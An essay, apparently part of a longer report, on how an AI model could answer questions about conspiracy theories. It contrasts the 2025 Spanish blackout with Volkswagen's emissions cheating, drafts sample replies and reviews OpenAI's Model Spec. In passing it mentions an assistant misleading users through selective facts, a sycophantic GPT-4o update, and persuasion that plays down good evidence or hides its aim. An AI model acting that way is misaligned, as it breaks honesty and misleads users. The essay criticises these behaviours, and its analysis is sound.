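Orain's *The National High Court has shelved the blackout case* (2026) reports that the court ended its investigation in January 2026. The judge, José Luis Calama, did not find even a "minimum indication" of terrorist sabotage. El Cronista describes the case as closed for good, but Ara's *Causes of the power outage* reports that the dismissal was provisional, which under Spanish law means the court can reopen the case if new evidence appears.

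When an assistant tells a user that investigators found no evidence of sabotage, it should say how thoroughly they looked, because finding nothing is stronger evidence when the search was likely to succeed. Suppose the user is 20 per cent confident of sabotage, or odds of 1 to 4, and the investigation would detect real sabotage nine times out of ten. It would then find nothing one time in ten if there had been sabotage, and every time if there had not, so the odds fall to 1 to 40, or about 2 per cent. If the investigation would have detected sabotage only half the time, the odds fall to 1 to 8, or about 11 per cent.

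An assistant could mislead the user by mentioning only the facts in the same record that suggest the opposite conclusion. A judge opened a cyberterrorism investigation the day after the blackout. The Spanish government's inquiry found "vulnerabilities, gaps or misconfigurations" in the security of the systems it examined. Some plant owners could not supply records showing why their plants had disconnected.

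### A draft reply

A reply to the user's question could read:

> No, investigators looked for sabotage and found no sign of it. The grid collapsed because the voltage rose out of control, and that had several causes. Spain's power stations weren't doing enough to hold the voltage down. Around midday, grid operators calmed some swings in the power flow, which pushed the voltage up. The high voltage then made power stations disconnect. Each disconnection raised it further, and the grid collapsed in about half a minute. A cyber-attack should have left traces in the control systems, but Spanish agencies inspected control centres, police checked thousands of the grid operator's recordings and emails, and they found no evidence of one. A judge shelved the case in January 2026. Nobody knows why some of the plants disconnected, because their records are missing, and the companies involved still disagree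 about who was to blame.

The answer comes first because people with a strong need for closure tend to seize on whatever they read first. "The voltage rose out of control" is also true, and it gives them something short and definite to remember. It describes what happened without blaming one company or technology, and the numbered steps explain why.

The third step may weaken the feeling that a big event needs a big cause. The first plants to disconnect were producing 355 megawatts, a small fraction of the 15,000 that Spain lost within seconds. A reader who sees how each disconnection led to the next does not need a powerful attacker to explain a blackout across two countries.

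The last paragraph limits the uncertainty to particular gaps, whereas "much remains unclear" would let the user fill in any explanation. WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’* (2026) quotes the panel's explanation that owners of some plants had no fault records to give it. The panel also could not establish the exact order of some events because some clocks were not synchronized closely enough. If a missing record turns up later, a user who has read about the gap is less likely to take it as proof that the first answer was a lie.

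A suspicious user might object that grid operators wrote the European report and that the Spanish state investigated itself. The objection is fair, since the panel included representatives from Spain. The assistant could reply without asking the user to trust any of the parties involved. Red Eléctrica and the power companies have spent more than a year accusing each other, and evidence of an outside attacker might have spared both some of the blame, although a successful attack would have embarrassed them too.

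We can only infer from the theory of seizing and freezing whether the draft would satisfy someone with a strong need for closure. An experiment could test this by measuring people's need for closure, then randomly giving them a bare rebuttal, a rebuttal with one replacement cause, or a rebuttal with several. The researchers would need to ask afterwards whether people believe in any single cause, not just sabotage. They should also ask again some weeks later, because a list of causes may be harder to remember than one culprit.

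### Volkswagen's emissions cheating

If a user asks whether people at Volkswagen secretly conspired to cheat on emissions tests, the answer is yes. An assistant that answered every question about a single cause with "no, there were several causes" would be wrong in this case.

Volkswagen fitted about 11 million diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests. The software turned the pollution controls fully on for the test and reduced them on the road. In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University measured the exhaust of cars in ordinary driving and found that one model emitted up to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. For more than a year, the company gave American regulators false technical explanations. It admitted the cheating in September 2015, and in 2017 it pleaded guilty in the United States to charges including conspiracy and obstruction of justice.

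A secret plan of this kind should leave hidden code, cars that behave differently in the laboratory, and people who knew about it. Investigators found all of these. The same test that counts against sabotage in Spain therefore supports a plot at Volkswagen. A short reply could be:

> Yes. Volkswagen installed software that cut pollution only when it detected an emissions test. The company pleaded guilty to conspiracy in the United States in 2017. The plea didn't settle how much each senior executive knew.

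The cheating had its own causes. Engineers could not meet the American limits with the engine the company wanted to sell, and regulators tested cars mostly in laboratories, where the software could recognise the procedure. These facts explain why the plan was tempting and why it went undetected for years. If the assistant listed them alongside the plot as equal causes, the user might think the company had merely struggled with difficult rules.

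The right answer also depends on when the user asks. In early 2015, an assistant that sided with the official explanation would have repeated Volkswagen's false story. A better reply would have been that the company's cars polluted far more on the road than in tests, that deliberate cheating was one possible reason, and that the company denied it.

### The same question one day after the blackout

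An assistant that answered "no" to the question about sabotage on 29 April 2025 would have been too confident. Spain's National High Court, the Audiencia Nacional (2025), opened an investigation that day with an order that described the cause as unknown and cyberterrorism as one possibility. Prime Minister Pedro Sánchez had said the government was not ruling anything out. Red Eléctrica had found no intrusion into its control systems but stressed that this conclusion was preliminary.

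Hardly anyone had yet had time to look for an attack. If one day of checks had a 5 per cent chance of detecting real sabotage, finding nothing would lower a user's confidence only from 20 per cent to about 19. A reply on that day could have been:

> Nobody has established the cause yet. Spain lost about 15 gigawatts of generation in five seconds, roughly 60 per cent of what it was using. The grid operator says its first checks found no break-in to its control systems, but a judge is investigating whether the blackout was cyberterrorism. Evidence of tampering would point to sabotage, while records of power stations shutting down in response to conditions on the grid would make a technical failure more likely. I would be wary of anyone who already claims to know the single cause.

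From this reply, the reader gets some definite facts and learns what evidence would settle the question. The assistant did something similar after the attempt on Donald Trump's life, and Costello and colleagues found that belief in a plot fell even though almost nothing was known about the gunman's motives.

On the first day, news agencies also gave a clear explanation that turned out to be unfounded. Carbon Brief reports that they attributed the blackout to a "rare atmospheric phenomenon", citing the Portuguese grid operator, which later said it had never made the statement. An assistant with web search could have found this explanation in several respectable outlets and repeated it confidently. A user who seized on it might have kept believing it after the outlets issued corrections.

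An assistant usually cannot contact users when better information arrives, but it can at least tell them what to look for, such as an official inquiry. In this case, a user who asked only on the first day would still think that nobody knows the cause, even though the Spanish government published its findings after 49 days and the European panel did so after almost 11 months.

### OpenAI's published rules

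Developers have to decide in advance how their assistants should handle questions from people who want a single cause. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Model Spec the company's "formal framework for model behavior". OpenAI publishes the Spec so that people outside the company can understand and help shape how its models behave.

The first version of OpenAI's Model Spec, from 2024, included the default behaviours "Don't try to change anyone's mind", "Assume an objective point of view" and "Express uncertainty", according to the blogger thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec*. OpenAI illustrated the first of these with a user who insists that the Earth is flat. The assistant was to state the scientific consensus once. If the user insisted again, it was to reply that everyone is entitled to their own beliefs and that it was not there to persuade them.

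This would allow the draft reply about the blackout but stop the assistant from continuing for three rounds, as in the debunking trials. This limit might sacrifice little, since in *Just the Facts* most of the fall in belief came from a single tailored message. But a user who replies with a question, such as "then why did the judge investigate?", deserves an answer, unlike one who just asserts "the Earth is flat!" without an argument.

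By February 2025, the headings had changed. thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, lists "Do not lie", "Don't be sycophantic" and a guideline that no topic is off limits, apart from some stricter prohibitions. These rules discourage a model from agreeing with the sabotage theory and from declining to discuss it. Another guideline, "Assume an objective point of view", is easier to misapply, because a model could follow it by giving every theory equal space. OpenAI classed the rules on lying, sycophancy and objectivity as "user-level", meaning they were defaults that a user or the company running an app could override.

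OpenAI has revised the Model Spec at least twice since the summer of 2026. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) records that an update on 18 August clarified how assistants should handle "false or unsupported premises", the problem posed by a question ending in "wasn't it?" According to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), a further revision on 29 October set out five core values, changed some default behaviours and removed most of the detailed guidance on style. The older headings therefore show how OpenAI's thinking has developed, but its current rules may differ.

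A published rule also does not guarantee the behaviour it describes. "Don't be sycophantic" was in the Model Spec in February 2025, about two months before OpenAI released the flattering update to GPT-4o. Outsiders could at least judge the update against the Model Spec.

### Whether an assistant should try to change beliefs unasked

Someone who asks whether sabotage caused the blackout has asked for an answer, and an accurate one will contradict them. It is harder to say what an assistant should do when nobody has asked. A user planning a holiday in Spain might mention that saboteurs caused the blackout. Another person might post the theory on social media. The researchers who ran the 2024 experiments have proposed that an AI account could reply to such posts with a rebuttal.

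Unlike participants in the debunking trials, neither of these people has agreed to discuss the belief with an AI. Someone who wants help with train times may reasonably resent a lecture on reactive power. If assistants routinely looked for beliefs to correct, users might also become more guarded. Hiding that aim would make matters worse, and it seems unnecessary, because in *Just the Facts* belief fell nearly as far when participants knew that the AI would try to change their minds.

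Someone also has to decide which beliefs are false. Volkswagen's denials were the official account until September 2015, and on 29 April 2025 a Spanish court considered cyberterrorism possible. A company that told its assistant to argue against all conspiracy theories would have been wrong about Volkswagen and premature about cyberterrorism. A rule based on evidence is safer than one based on official statements, because applying it means checking who has looked for a plot, how thoroughly, and what they found. But a company still has to train the model to apply the rule, and its employees have political views and commercial interests.

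A mistake by one company can also reach many people at once. Suppose 20 newspapers each serve a twentieth of a country's readers, and each independently has a 5 per cent chance of getting a story wrong. On average, 5 per cent of readers will believe the wrong version, and there is practically no chance that all of them will. If everyone instead asks one assistant with the same error rate, the average is still 5 per cent, but there is a one in 20 chance that everyone gets the wrong answer and nobody has a correct version to compare it with.

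Real newspapers are less independent of one another than this, as the spread of the story about the atmospheric phenomenon shows, and people can choose between several assistants. But the companies train their models on much of the same text, so a second assistant may repeat the first one's mistake. The danger is greatest for recent events and obscure subjects, which have few reliable sources.

People who favour correcting false beliefs can reply that leaving them uncorrected also has effects. If an assistant helps someone write an angry letter about the "saboteurs" without comment, the user may take this as agreement. If it declines to discuss the blackout, the user may get a worse answer elsewhere. This is a good argument for answering questions honestly, but a weaker one for raising the subject with people who did not ask, because an assistant does not strengthen a belief by staying silent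 when nobody has mentioned it.

A second reply is that an assistant doesn't have to try to persuade anyone. The inform-only prompt in *Just the Facts* worked about as well as the persuasive one, so a developer could apparently drop the instruction to persuade without losing much effectiveness. The two prompts would produce similar replies to someone who is wrong about the blackout, but the replies should differ more when the user is right. An assistant told to persuade a user out of a theory has a reason to play down good evidence for it, whereas one told to inform the user should say that the evidence supports the theory.

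People also disagree about why the replies are persuasive. Costello and colleagues suggest that humans might do just as well if they could supply comparable evidence, in which case the assistant resembles a well-informed friend. Wardle and colleagues suggest that some users may defer to the machine because they do not understand how it produces its claims. They point out that one person may see a reply as expert knowledge while another sees it as a company's script. The experiments with a supposed human expert count against deference to the machine as the main explanation, but the promotion experiments suggest that many people cannot tell a sound argument from a plausible one.

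An assistant can reduce this problem by making its answer easy to check. For the blackout, it could link to the panel's report and to coverage of the judge's decision, and mention that the power companies dispute Red Eléctrica's account. Few users will read a 472-page report, but journalists and other critics can, and they may notice if the assistant has misrepresented it.

How far an assistant should go in correcting a passing remark depends on what the user wants to do. The holiday planner's belief about sabotage doesn't affect the itinerary, so the assistant can leave it alone. If the user wants to publish an article accusing a named engineer of sabotage, the false claim could seriously harm the engineer, and the assistant should raise it before helping. For requests between these two, a one-sentence correction is often enough. If someone wants to prepare for another blackout "in case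 the saboteurs come back", the assistant could give advice on torches and water and mention that investigators found a technical failure.
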